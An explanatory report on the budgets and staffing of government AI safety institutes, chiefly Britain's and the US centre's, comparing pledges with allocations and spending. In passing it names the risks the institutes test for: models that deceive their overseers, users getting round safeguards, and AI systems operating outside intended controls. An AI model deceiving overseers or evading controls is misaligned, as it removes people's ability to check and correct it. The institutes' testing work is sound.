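# Government AI safety institutes: money and staff promised and delivered

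## The institutes, the promises, and how public money and posts are counted

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments have followed, some using quite different names. Many announced a sum of money or a hiring target early on. Budgets, accounts and staff lists come later and usually cover something narrower than the announcement, so any comparison of promise with delivery has to distinguish between these kinds of figures.

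### What the institutes do

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, sets out three jobs. The first is evaluation, through structured tests of what a model can do and how it can go wrong, including whether it would help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon, how easily users get round its safeguards, and whether it deceives the people overseeing it. The second is basic research on AI safety, and the third is passing findings between companies, governments, academics and the public. The institute does not regulate or certify any model as safe, and it has no say over whether a company releases one.

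*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as similar technical government bodies that focus on testing and have no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office regulates the whole EU AI market, and one unit inside it does most of the work that an institute does elsewhere. The office's total budget and headcount are therefore a poor measure of what the EU spends on testing.

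### Ten bodies and their founding dates

A founding date can mark an announcement, an opening day, or a new label on a centre that already existed. In order of date:

- United States, 1 November 2023. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gives the day of the announcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) assigned the job to NIST, the US standards agency. The US centre has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025.
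- United Kingdom, 2 November 2023. Ministers turned the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had begun that April as the Foundation Model Taskforce, into a permanent institute, as they announced in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025.
- European Union, early 2024: the AI Office.
- Japan, 14 February 2024. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), from the Japanese economy ministry, places it inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body.
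- Singapore, 22 May 2024. The government gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre itself dates from June 2022, when ministers launched it through IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), a release from the country's media and technology regulator.
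- Canada, November 2024, seven months after the government first pledged money for it.
- South Korea, 27 November 2024, when the institute opened in Pangyo, south of Seoul, as The Korea Times (2024) reported.
- France, January 2025: INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.
- India, January 2025, by announcement.
- Australia, November 2025, also by announcement.

The list is still growing. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute, and the government formally announced it on 31 August, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. The list also differs from the membership of the international network of institutes. The ten members in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) include Kenya but not India.

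### What governments promised at Bletchley and Seoul

That network grew out of two summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They resolved to support an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI, and listed "public sector capability" among the things to develop. The declaration does not mention an institute, a sum of money or a number of staff.

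On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met with ten AI companies and went further. The governments agreed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which they "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in their own capacity to test models. They would also look into lending one another staff. This is the nearest thing to a promise of resources in any of the summit texts, but it leaves each government to judge its own circumstances. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) uses a stronger verb, describing the same countries as having "committed" to state-led testing and research, but keeps the qualifier about circumstances. The only sum in the summary, £80 million, was for a programme to support responsible AI in Africa, not for institutes.

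South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), in which they supported efforts to "create or expand" institutes, research programmes or other relevant bodies. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), they declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network and listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as shared tests and technical resources. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024) that they planned to exchange good practice and test data through their institutes.

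Again there is no sum and no staff number. The UK government's press release on the network, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, does include a sum, but it is Britain's own £100 million for the UK institute. No other government committed to a matching sum.

The summit texts give no standard for judging delivery, so only national promises can be checked. The German case shows how little the Seoul commitment requires. Pralle and colleagues describe Germany's 2026 decision as fulfilling that commitment. The institute began as a "virtual" one, a nucleus that draws on existing capacity at the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator. Under the Seoul wording, this counts as delivery just as much as a new building with two hundred staff would.

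### From pledge to money spent

A national promise starts as a pledge, a sum or staff number that a government announces publicly before or without a budget decision. A pledge provides no money by itself. It often covers several years, may include money that a predecessor or host body already had, and may carry conditions. The UK institute's founding paper promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as a yearly amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. The paper didn't state the yearly amount. A newer pledge came in October 2026, when HM Treasury set out its AI plans in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) a few days before the Budget. The extra money for the UK institute was £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

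The next type of figure is the budget request, the sum that a government or president asks the legislature to grant. Requests are formal documents with a figure for a given year, which makes them look firmer than they are. They can also combine funding for several activities. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes a US request for an extra $47.7 million that covered the US centre along with other federal work on AI research, standards and testing. Even if Congress had granted the full amount, that would not have determined how much the centre got.

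The United States has a further step called authorisation, in which a law permits spending up to a limit but provides no money. In October 2024 companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote to Congress asking it to authorise the US centre before the end of the year. They also asked for the necessary resources, since authorisation would not provide them. Authorisation does give a body a basis in statute, which a later administration cannot remove on its own.

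Money arrives through an appropriation, a law that provides it for a given year. Because AI safety institutes are so small, legislatures usually vote money for the department or agency above them, which then decides each institute's allocation, the share of its granted budget that it assigns to that body. Officials may or may not publish this figure. Japan's institute sits in a technology promotion agency, South Korea's in a state-funded electronics research institute and Singapore's in a university, so the national budget may list each host but not the institute.

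The last figure is the outturn, the money spent in the year, which is known only afterwards from the accounts. Outturn falls below allocation when hiring is slow or a computing contract starts late. It can also exceed the allocation if a department transfers money in during the year. American accounts separate obligations, which the government is legally bound to pay, from outlays, which the Treasury has paid out. A large contract signed in September can therefore count as an obligation in one financial year and an outlay in the next.

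Time periods cause as much trouble as stages. The British financial year runs from April to March and the American federal one from October to September, so Britain's 2024–25 and America's FY2025 share only six months. Some sums have no stated period. Allen and Adamson could not establish how many years Canada's pledge of C$50 million was meant to cover. Two studies published in autumn 2024 also differ on the UK institute's budget. Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030, or about £17 million a year over six years, while Allen and Adamson's sources put the budget at roughly £50 million a year.

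Some support is not part of an institute's budget. The UK institute, for example, received priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of public supercomputers. An institute that rented the same computing would have a much larger budget but be no better equipped.

### From hiring target to people at work

Staff numbers pass through similar stages. A target is like a pledge, an approved post is a job that the department has agreed to and set money aside for, and a filled post has somebody in it. The difference between approved and filled posts is the number of vacancies. Vacancies are to be expected, because institutes must compete for engineers and scientists with far richer AI companies, as *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out. Even after a candidate accepts, security checks and notice periods can keep a post empty for months.

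Filled posts can be counted by headcount or in full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time workers count as one. Official tables often use FTE, while press releases often use headcount.

Some people work at an institute without being its employees. A secondee is on loan from another employer, which may keep paying the salary. Governments planned for secondees from the start. The Bletchley testing statement mentions them, and in its founding paper the UK government thanked companies and civil society groups that had offered to send people. A contractor sells work for a fixed task or period, and the cost is usually counted under purchases, not pay. If a government freezes hiring, an institute may be able to keep projects going with contractors, and its staff count will then fall while its spending stays roughly level.

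How staff are counted makes a large difference for institutes this small. Allen and Adamson estimated, from public statements and private conversations with officials, that the more established institutes each had roughly 20 to 30 staff in autumn 2024. Including or excluding three secondees would change a total of that size by 10 to 15 per cent.

### An invented example

Suppose a government pledges 100 million over five years for a new institute. In the first year, the department allocates 15 million and the institute spends 9 million. The department approves 30 posts and the institute fills 18.

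The minister can truthfully speak of a 100 million institute. A critic can truthfully reply that after a fifth of the period the institute has spent 9 per cent of the money. Against an even split of 20 million a year, the allocation is 75 per cent of what one might expect and the outturn is 45 per cent. Dividing money by people widens the spread:

| Calculation | Money per person |
|---|---|
| Whole pledge ÷ filled posts | 5.6 million |
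| Year-one allocation ÷ filled posts | 830,000 |
| Year-one outturn ÷ filled posts | 500,000 |
| Year-one outturn ÷ approved posts | 300,000 |

The top row makes the institute look very well funded, and the bottom row makes it look badly underfunded. Only the third row compares like with like, because it divides money spent by the number of staff in post.

The first-year allocation of 15 million is not enough to tell whether the government is breaking its promise. New bodies start small, and allocations of 15, 18, 21, 23 and 23 million would add up to the full 100 million pledged, whereas five years at 15 million would add up to 75 million, a quarter short. Actual spending is a little more informative. To spend the full pledge, the institute would now need to average almost 23 million a year for four years, about two and a half times what it spent in the first.

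Empty posts may explain why the money went unspent. Spending and staffing both came in at 60 per cent of plan, and the institute spent 500,000 for each filled post, the same amount the department had allowed for each approved one. A bigger allocation would probably not have helped that year, whereas higher pay or faster security checks might have. If the institute had filled all 30 posts and still spent only 9 million, late computing contracts or projects that never started would be more likely explanations.

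If four of the 18 employees work half-time, and the institute also has three secondees and five contractors, it has 16 FTE on its own payroll, 18 employees and 26 people doing its work. The figure of 26 could appear in a press release and the figure of 16 in the department's accounts.

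## British budget records: from the £100 million pledge to yearly allocations

Britain's record starts with a pledge of £100 million in April 2023. From April 2025 it also includes yearly allocations from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the UK institute's parent ministry, which show fairly exactly what the department planned to give the institute. From April 2026 DSIT planned to give less than before, until the Treasury announced a further £120 million that October. The institute's actual spending is much harder to find.

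### What the £100 million was for

On 24 April 2023, before the institute existed, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million in "initial start-up funding" for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that developers train on huge data sets and that people can use for many tasks. According to the government's press release that day, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would follow the model of Britain's COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce and report directly to the two ministers.

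The taskforce was to invest the £100 million in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", with the first pilots in public services within six months. Ministers wanted Britain to lead on safety and have "sovereign" capability in the technology, and they wanted public services and the wider economy to adopt it. They did not divide the money between these aims or say how many years it would cover, although calling it "initial" implied that more would follow. Another £900 million or so was for a supercomputer and a pool of computing for researchers.

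Within eight months the job had narrowed. The transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) shows that Donelan did not mention buying AI for public services when she listed the new institute's functions for MPs in December 2023. When an MP asked whether public spending on computing was a first step towards a British large language model, she said no. The government still used the £100 million figure, and around the Seoul summit in May 2024 it was presenting the money as Britain's investment in the institute.

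The government later returned to its ambition to build national capability, with separate money. DSIT's annual report and accounts for 2025–26 record that it set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with up to £500 million (DSIT, 2026). Whether the government delivered the original £100 million depends on what counts as delivery. The figures below suggest that the government has put that much, or soon will have, into a body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The institute's budget can't show whether the taskforce spent £100 million on the mixture of things ministers announced in April 2023, because most of them were no longer in the remit when the institute was set up.

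### Spending before April 2025

It is unclear how much of the £100 million was spent in 2023–24 and 2024–25, and the institute's founding paper gives no amount for either year. A month after it was published, Donelan told a committee of MPs in at least three answers that Britain was investing more than any other country in AI safety, or in "this agenda", but she gave no amount in any of them. Graham Stringer, a member of the committee, asked what percentage of the department's resources went on AI. Sarah Munby, then the department's top civil servant, said the share was hard to define and gave a staff count instead. She said about 120 of a little over 2,000 people worked in the department's dedicated AI teams, including the institute.

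Two financial years lie between the pledge and April 2025. If the £100 million had covered those two years, it would have averaged £50 million a year, roughly the yearly budget that Allen and Adamson heard from their sources in autumn 2024. The match is only suggestive, because a taskforce that started from scratch in 2023 would not have spent evenly, and someone may have arrived at the £50 million figure by dividing £100 million by two.

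DSIT's planned allocations for 2025–26 and 2026–27 total £126 million. If the institute spends close to plan, total spending will pass £100 million by March 2027, even if the taskforce and the institute spent nothing before April 2025. The pledge to fund a body that studies advanced AI therefore looks sound, but there is no way to test whether the money arrived on time, because ministers never set a deadline.

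### £66 million, then £60 million a year

In its research and development (R&D) allocations for 2025–26, published on 4 April 2025, the department gave the institute £66 million, which it described as "continued investment" (DSIT, 2025). This was about half of one per cent of the department's £13.9 billion R&D budget. The National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, got almost twice as much.

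The Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years ahead, gave DSIT £2 billion to carry out the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Of this, £240 million was for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covered 2026–27 to 2029–30. Over those four years, £240 million averages £60 million a year, which is £6 million less than the institute already had.

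DSIT confirmed the division that autumn. In its R&D plans to 2029–30, published on 30 October 2025, DSIT (2025) lists £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, or £240 million over those four years. The headline sum for the institute thus rose from £100 million to £240 million, although its yearly budget was about to fall.

The allocation falls by 9 per cent in April 2026 and then stays level. Over the four years the institute gets £24 million less than it would have got at £66 million a year. DSIT writes in a footnote that the funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations", which is an odd description of a lower budget. The department does not explain the wording, but perhaps 2025–26 included one-off costs, such as equipment, or officials expected savings or money from another budget.

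The decrease in the institute's budget is also unusual because DSIT's R&D budget as a whole was due to grow faster than prices over the same period. Seven of the nine organisations and programmes in the table get more cash in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, more than doubles its budget, from £184 million to £400 million. Only the institute and the British contribution to EU programmes end lower. The department explains that the EU line falls because a temporary guarantee scheme for researchers is winding down and Britain's agreement with the EU includes an automatic correction. The institute's line is also the only one with the same number in all four years, which suggests that somebody divided a total by four rather than building up a plan from posts and contracts.

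The founding paper came closest to a promise when it gave a yearly amount for the rest of the decade. The government's plans are for a lower figure, but they do run to March 2030. An institute that knows its budget four years ahead can offer staff longer contracts and sign longer agreements than one that waits for each year's decision. The length of the plans is partly an accident of British accounting. R&D counts as capital spending even where it pays for salaries, and DSIT (2026) explains in a memorandum to Parliament on its 2026–27 budget that the Spending Review fixed capital budgets to 2029–30 but day-to-day budgets only to 2028–29.

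The funding cannot be compared with the promised amount, because the promise referred to the 2024–25 budget, which was not stated. If that budget was near £50 million, then £60 million is an increase, at least in cash terms. The £66 million for 2025–26 was a one-year allocation that nobody had promised to repeat.

### The same money after inflation

A flat cash budget buys less every year. The table below converts the allocations into 2025–26 prices, assuming annual inflation of either 2 per cent, the Bank of England's target, or 3 per cent. These are illustrations, not forecasts, though the higher rate is plausible. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the conflict in the Middle East and the war in Ukraine have pushed up costs for families and businesses.

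| £ million | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation in cash | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| In 2025–26 prices, 2% inflation | 66 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| In 2025–26 prices, 3% inflation | 66 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 54.9 | 53.3 |

On these assumptions, the 2029–30 budget is worth 16 to 19 per cent less than the 2025–26 budget. To keep its 2025–26 purchasing power, the institute would have needed £277 million to £284 million over the four years, or £37 million to £44 million more than the £240 million it was due to get. The real cut may be larger, because the institute competes with AI companies for staff and specialist pay may rise faster than general prices.

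### The figure on the institute's website

The lower allocation took effect on 1 April 2026, but on 11 June the AI Security Institute's website still advertised "£66m in funding per financial year and long-term resourcing commitments". That amount was correct only for 2025–26, and presenting it as a yearly rate had been inconsistent with the department's own plans since October 2025.

The £66 million on the institute's website was probably out of date, in which case anyone who took the budget from there that summer had a figure 10 per cent too high. DSIT moves money between programmes during the year and could have topped the institute back up to that amount. But it told Parliament in its memorandum of 27 May 2026 that the Treasury had provided no additional funding since the Spending Review, so any top-up would have had to come from another part of the department.

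### What the institute spent

DSIT calls the allocations in its table "a guide" that will not necessarily match actual spending. The department may carry money into the next year when a project runs late, take it from a programme that underspends, or drop work that disappoints and put more into work that succeeds. The memorandum has a similar warning for 2026–27, when ministers may decide during the year where to redeploy unspent money. The institute could gain or lose money this way, but losing it looks like the greater risk because the institute struggles to fill its posts.

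Money carried forward from one year can also make the next year's budget look more generous than it is. The capital budget of Building Digital UK, the government's broadband programme, rose by £161 million in 2026–27, but DSIT had moved £34.3 million of that from the previous year. If the institute had spent only £56 million of its £66 million in 2025–26 and DSIT had let it keep the rest, its budget would rise to £70 million in 2026–27 without any new money.

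In the department's annual report for 2025–26, published on 14 July 2026, the permanent secretary, Emran Mian, summarises the institute's year without giving any sum of money. The summary lists tests of more than 30 advanced models, a first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, access agreements with the major developers, and growth to over 100 technical staff. Among the department's goals, the institute comes under "technology you can trust". The only indicator the department tracks for that goal is the share of adults who have recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online, which has little to do with testing advanced AI.

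The way Parliament grants money also makes a separate figure for the institute unlikely. Officials divide the department's total into broad headings, and the audited accounts compare spending with budget under the same headings. AI comes under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", together with broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator. For 2026–27 DSIT asked for £451.1 million of capital under this heading, up 89 per cent from £238.3 million the year before, while the institute's allocation fell by 9 per cent. Most of the rise was for public computing and for a fund that buys stakes in AI start-ups. The institute's money probably sits under this heading, so the total would show a £213 million increase but not the institute's £6 million cut.

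The memorandum's more detailed list of capital spending has a £0.5 million line for the Information Commissioner's Office but no line for the institute's £60 million. That money is presumably included in "other costs", a line of £1.2 billion.

The October 2025 table and the memorandum of the following May give different 2026–27 figures for the bodies that do have their own line. The Met Office's rose from £327 million to £344.9 million, and the National Measurement System's from £131 million to £136.6 million. Both differences are around 5 per cent, though the two documents may not count quite the same things, since one covers R&D and the other all capital spending. A change of that size would be £3 million for the institute.

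The institute's actual spending is therefore uncertain for every year since 2023. The department must know the figures, and a written question from an MP or a freedom of information request could get them released. The break-up of DSIT in 2026 may make yearly spending harder to track.

Even a complete set of allocations would leave other gaps:

- The £66 million and £60 million are R&D money. DSIT has a separate administration budget of £410.7 million for 2026–27, and if this pays for any of the institute's offices, lawyers or policy staff, the true cost of the institute is higher.
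- There is no split between pay, computing, grants and contracts. The institute advertises that it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers, without explaining whether that comes out of its own budget. If it all did, in a single year, it would take up over a fifth of the £66 million.
- Support in kind, such as priority access to public supercomputers, does not appear at all.

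### The extra £120 million

The plan for £60 million a year had been in force for less than seven months when the Treasury changed it. In its announcement of 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury tied the additional £120 million to testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, but did not say what period the money covered. Other items in the same package had a stated time frame. The Treasury promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs, and Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, lists £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute. On Budget day, Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, again reported the £120 million as a single sum, now part of a package of more than £700 million.

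How much the £120 million adds each year depends almost entirely on how many years it covers, which is not given. The table is based on the assumptions that this money comes on top of the £60 million a year and that the Treasury spreads it evenly.

| Years that the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Yearly total | Change from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 only | £120m | £180m | +173% |
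| 2027–28 and 2028–29 | £60m | £120m | +82% |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40m | £100m | +52% |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30m | £90m | +36% |
| 2027–28 to 2031–32 | £24m | £84m | +27% |

The third row is the most natural reading, because half of 2026–27 had passed by the time of the Budget and the department's existing plans stop in 2029–30. That reading would give the institute £100 million a year, so each year would match the whole 2023 pledge. The last row runs to 2031–32, the final year of the official forecast that accompanies the Budget, but its yearly total holds only to 2029–30 because there are no plans for the institute after that. The first row is the least plausible, since few organisations could triple their spending in a year and then return to the earlier level.

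In all five cases, the institute is better off than in 2025–26, even after inflation. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, its 2029–30 budget would be worth less than its 2025–26 budget only if the Treasury spread the money over more than eight years. If the whole sum falls within the four years of the Spending Review, the total for those years rises from £240 million to £360 million, an average of £90 million a year.

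This depends on what the money is "additional" to, which the Treasury did not specify. The obvious baseline is the £60 million a year, but that is a planning figure the department can revise. If officials cut it by £10 million a year while the new money arrived, the institute would gain £90 million over three years instead of £120 million, and the Treasury's announcement would still be accurate.

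Some of the other money in the package funds work related to the institute's. A new National Agentic Security Unit gets £40 million to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, and the institute already researches how to control such systems. Another £70 million is for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £165 million is for protection against biological threats. The biological programme will also get up to £200 million worth of free access to AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this is part of the institute's budget, so that budget is becoming a less complete measure of what Britain spends on the dangers of advanced AI.

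Parliament still has to approve the money. Any money for 2026–27 would go into the Supplementary Estimate, in which departments revise their budgets late in the year, and the rest into the Main Estimates from 2027–28. If those documents keep their present headings, neither will show the institute's share, and the next edition of the R&D allocation table is more likely to give a yearly figure.

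## American budget records: requests, appropriations and borrowed money

Britain publishes a yearly allocation for its institute, but readers have to piece together the US centre's yearly funding from budget requests, the instructions Congress attaches to its spending laws, and a loan. Congress gave the centre $10 million for FY2024 and up to $10 million for FY2026, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million across FY2025 and FY2026. President Trump has asked for $27 million for FY2027, which began on 1 October 2026, but as of early December Congress had not passed a full-year budget.

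### Where the centre sits in the budget

Congress funds NIST, the centre's parent agency, through three accounts: research, programmes for industry, and buildings. The centre's money comes from the research account. The law gives only a total for that account, and the two appropriations committees explain how to divide it in a joint explanatory statement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis of the FY2026 deal, notes that the statement is not part of the law's text but that Congress orders agencies to follow it.

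Until recently NIST's own requests were no more detailed, because they grouped most research under "laboratory programs". The FY2027 request splits the research account into seven new programmes, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). One of the seven has a separate line for AI, and the centre is only part of that line. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the centre's budget in a single sentence and does not show the centre separately on its organisation charts.

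### FY2024 and FY2025: the first $10 million and a refused increase

The White House sent Congress its FY2024 budget in March 2023, almost eight months before the Commerce Department announced the centre, so the budget could not have requested money for it by name. Congress still provided $10 million. *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, published in mid-2024 by the London think tank OMFIF, calls this the centre's "total funding package" and compares it with Britain's £100 million. The American figure covered one year, while the British one was a pledge with no stated period.

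The Biden administration asked for far more for FY2025. Its March 2024 request included the extra $47.7 million that Allen and Adamson reported. That money also covered other AI work, so it is the most the centre could have gained.

Congress never passed a regular FY2025 bill for NIST. It passed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level. NIST's laboratory funding was $857.2 million in both FY2024 and FY2025, according to its March 2026 slides (NIST, 2026), so Congress granted none of the requested increase. NIST's total fell from $1,460 million to $1,157 million, but only because the FY2025 law left out earmarks, the projects that members of Congress choose for particular places and organisations, many of them outside NIST.

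NIST could still have moved money to the centre from other research, and it is unclear how much it gave the centre that year. NIST recalculated its FY2025 figures under its new budget headings, including one for AI, which gives a partial view. It had $51.0 million for all its AI work and obligated $38.2 million, or 75 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for quantum research in the same programme. Something slowed AI spending in particular, possibly the 2025 hiring freeze. The combined figure does not show whether the slowdown was in the centre or in NIST's other AI teams. If it was in the centre, a larger appropriation would not have helped much that year.

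### FY2026: a ceiling inside a floor

In June 2025, when the centre got its present name, the Trump administration was asking Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It is unclear how much of the smaller budget was for the centre. A House subcommittee rejected the cut and proposed $1.28 billion for NIST, nearly $123 million more than the year before.

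The final deal went further and gave NIST $1,847 million in total. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and the president signed it on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee presented the total as a rejection of the president's plan to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million. But $663 million of it was earmarks, and without them NIST's laboratory money fell by $13 million.

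In the explanatory statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on its AI research and measurement science. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" was to expand NIST's AI efforts through the centre.

"No less than" sets a minimum, so NIST would be breaking the instruction if it spent only $50 million on AI. Because "up to" sets a maximum, NIST could give the centre any smaller sum, or even nothing, and still comply. It could have given the centre $10 million and its other AI teams $45 million, or the centre $3 million and the others $52 million. Congress also barred agencies from cutting any programme listed in the statement without the committees' approval, but that rule gives little protection to a programme whose listed sum is a maximum.

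It is less clear whether the $10 million caps all of the centre's spending. Read strictly, it does, but it could also limit only how much of the $55 million may go towards *expanding* work through the centre, which would let NIST add money from elsewhere in its research account. IFP, a Washington think tank that supports a larger centre, estimates that NIST's leaders can move roughly 70 per cent of that account as they see fit. NIST describes the centre's "existing base" as $11 million, slightly more than the possible cap.

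### How $10 million became $55 million

Several published accounts blurred the two clauses. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a press release for an advocacy group, wrote that the bill gave "up to $55 million" for NIST's AI work, presenting a minimum as a maximum, and did not mention the centre. In April 2026 the same group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), sent appropriators a letter, signed by more than two dozen organisations, that gave both sums and made clear that the smaller was part of the larger. But the letter described the $10 million as "allocated" to the centre, as if NIST had to spend it there.

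*NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026), an article on a grants website, shows how the whole amount can end up credited to the centre. The headline puts all $55 million under AI safety. The text then assigns $10 million to the centre under its new name and $45 million to other research, "including the AI Safety Institute's work" on testing models. The AI Safety Institute is the centre's former name, so a reader who knows this and trusts the article will conclude that the centre gets a share of both sums, or all $55 million.

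The mistake makes the centre's budget look five and a half times as large as Congress allowed. It also makes the budget look close to the UK institute's, when the actual American figure, at 2024 exchange rates, was about an eighth of the £60 million Britain had planned for the following year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) uses the correct wording, "up to $10 million for the center".

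### The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund

The centre also has money that Congress did not appropriate to it directly. According to IFP, the Technology Modernization Fund lent the centre $10 million, spread over FY2025 and FY2026. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their technology.

The loan dates from before June 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The loan's purpose was narrower than the centre's current job. It was meant to help federal agencies adopt AI safely by funding work to build evaluation tools, test AI models and their safeguards, and develop good practice. IFP reasonably counts the loan towards the centre's general budget because the work overlaps, but the centre may not be able to spend the money freely.

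IFP's widely used figure of $15 million for FY2026 adds half of the loan to the $10 million from Congress. NIST's accounts suggest a slightly different split, as they record a $4.3 million transfer from GSA in FY2025 "for IT modernization". That was probably the first part of the loan, which would leave $5.7 million for FY2026 and bring that year's total to about $16 million. NIST's table shows no GSA transfer for FY2026, but its officials may have drawn up that column before the money arrived.

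It is unclear whether NIST has to repay the money. IFP calls it a loan but gives no terms. Under the 2017 law that created the fund, agencies agree to repayment terms in writing, normally over no more than five years. Since 2021 the fund's managers have also accepted partial repayment for some projects. NIST's FY2027 request shows no transfers out of its research account from FY2025 through FY2027. That could mean that repayment starts later, that the loan is largely forgiven, or that repayments are recorded under another heading.

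Repaying the whole $10 million loan from the centre's budget over five years would take $2 million a year, a fifth of a $10 million appropriation. Even without any repayment, the centre lost about a third of its yearly funding at the end of September 2026, when the loan was due to run out, unless it had some of the money left to carry forward.

### FY2027: more for the centre, less for NIST

The president's FY2027 request, published in April 2026, would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million while cutting NIST's total from $1,847 million to $854 million. About $11 million of the $16 million increase is for rapid testing of new American and foreign AI systems, including for threats to national security. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models.

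*NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 presentation by NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), later showed the centre's funding rising from $11 million to $28 million, $1 million more than the $27 million in the request. The extra million is probably a double count of the $0.9 million that NIST adds to its AI line for rising costs. Congress's limit was $10 million, so the $11 million base may already include that $0.9 million. The $17 million rise in the whole AI line, from $56 million to $73 million, also includes it, so adding $17 million to the base would then count it twice. The House Science Committee and IFP both use the request's figure of $27 million, which is the better one.

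The increase to $27 million would be 145 per cent over the $11 million base, but only 80 per cent over the $15 million that the centre had in FY2026, including the loan.

NIST says the extra $16 million would pay for 34 new posts, but it expects to fill them gradually and budgets for only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year. Salaries and benefits account for $5.1 million, or 32 per cent of the increase. Another $3.0 million is for research contracts, $2.1 million for other outside services, $1.9 million for communications and utilities, and $1.8 million for equipment, with smaller items making up the rest. Once all 34 people work a full year, pay and benefits would cost about $1.7 million more, which would have to come out of the other items if the budget stayed at $27 million.

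NIST proposes to measure results by counting its published reports on tests of advanced models. It expects to publish eight in 2027 with the budget increase and four without it, and from 2029 twelve a year with the increase and five without. A centre with two and a half times the budget would therefore publish about twice as many reports. The count is a crude measure, because one report may take far more work than another and some of the testing will never be public.

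The cut to the rest of NIST is smaller than the headline figure but still severe. The table uses Gates and Szakal's figures, with both kinds of earmark combined.

| $ million | FY2025 granted | FY2026 granted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Programmes for industry | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
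| Earmarks | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| **Total** | **1,157.0** | **1,847.1** | **854.0** | **1,299.8** |
| Total without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |

The request would cut NIST's budget by 54 per cent with earmarks included, or 28 per cent without them. Presidents' budgets routinely leave earmarks out, and most of that money would not have gone to NIST's own staff. More than half of the smaller cut comes from closing a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers.

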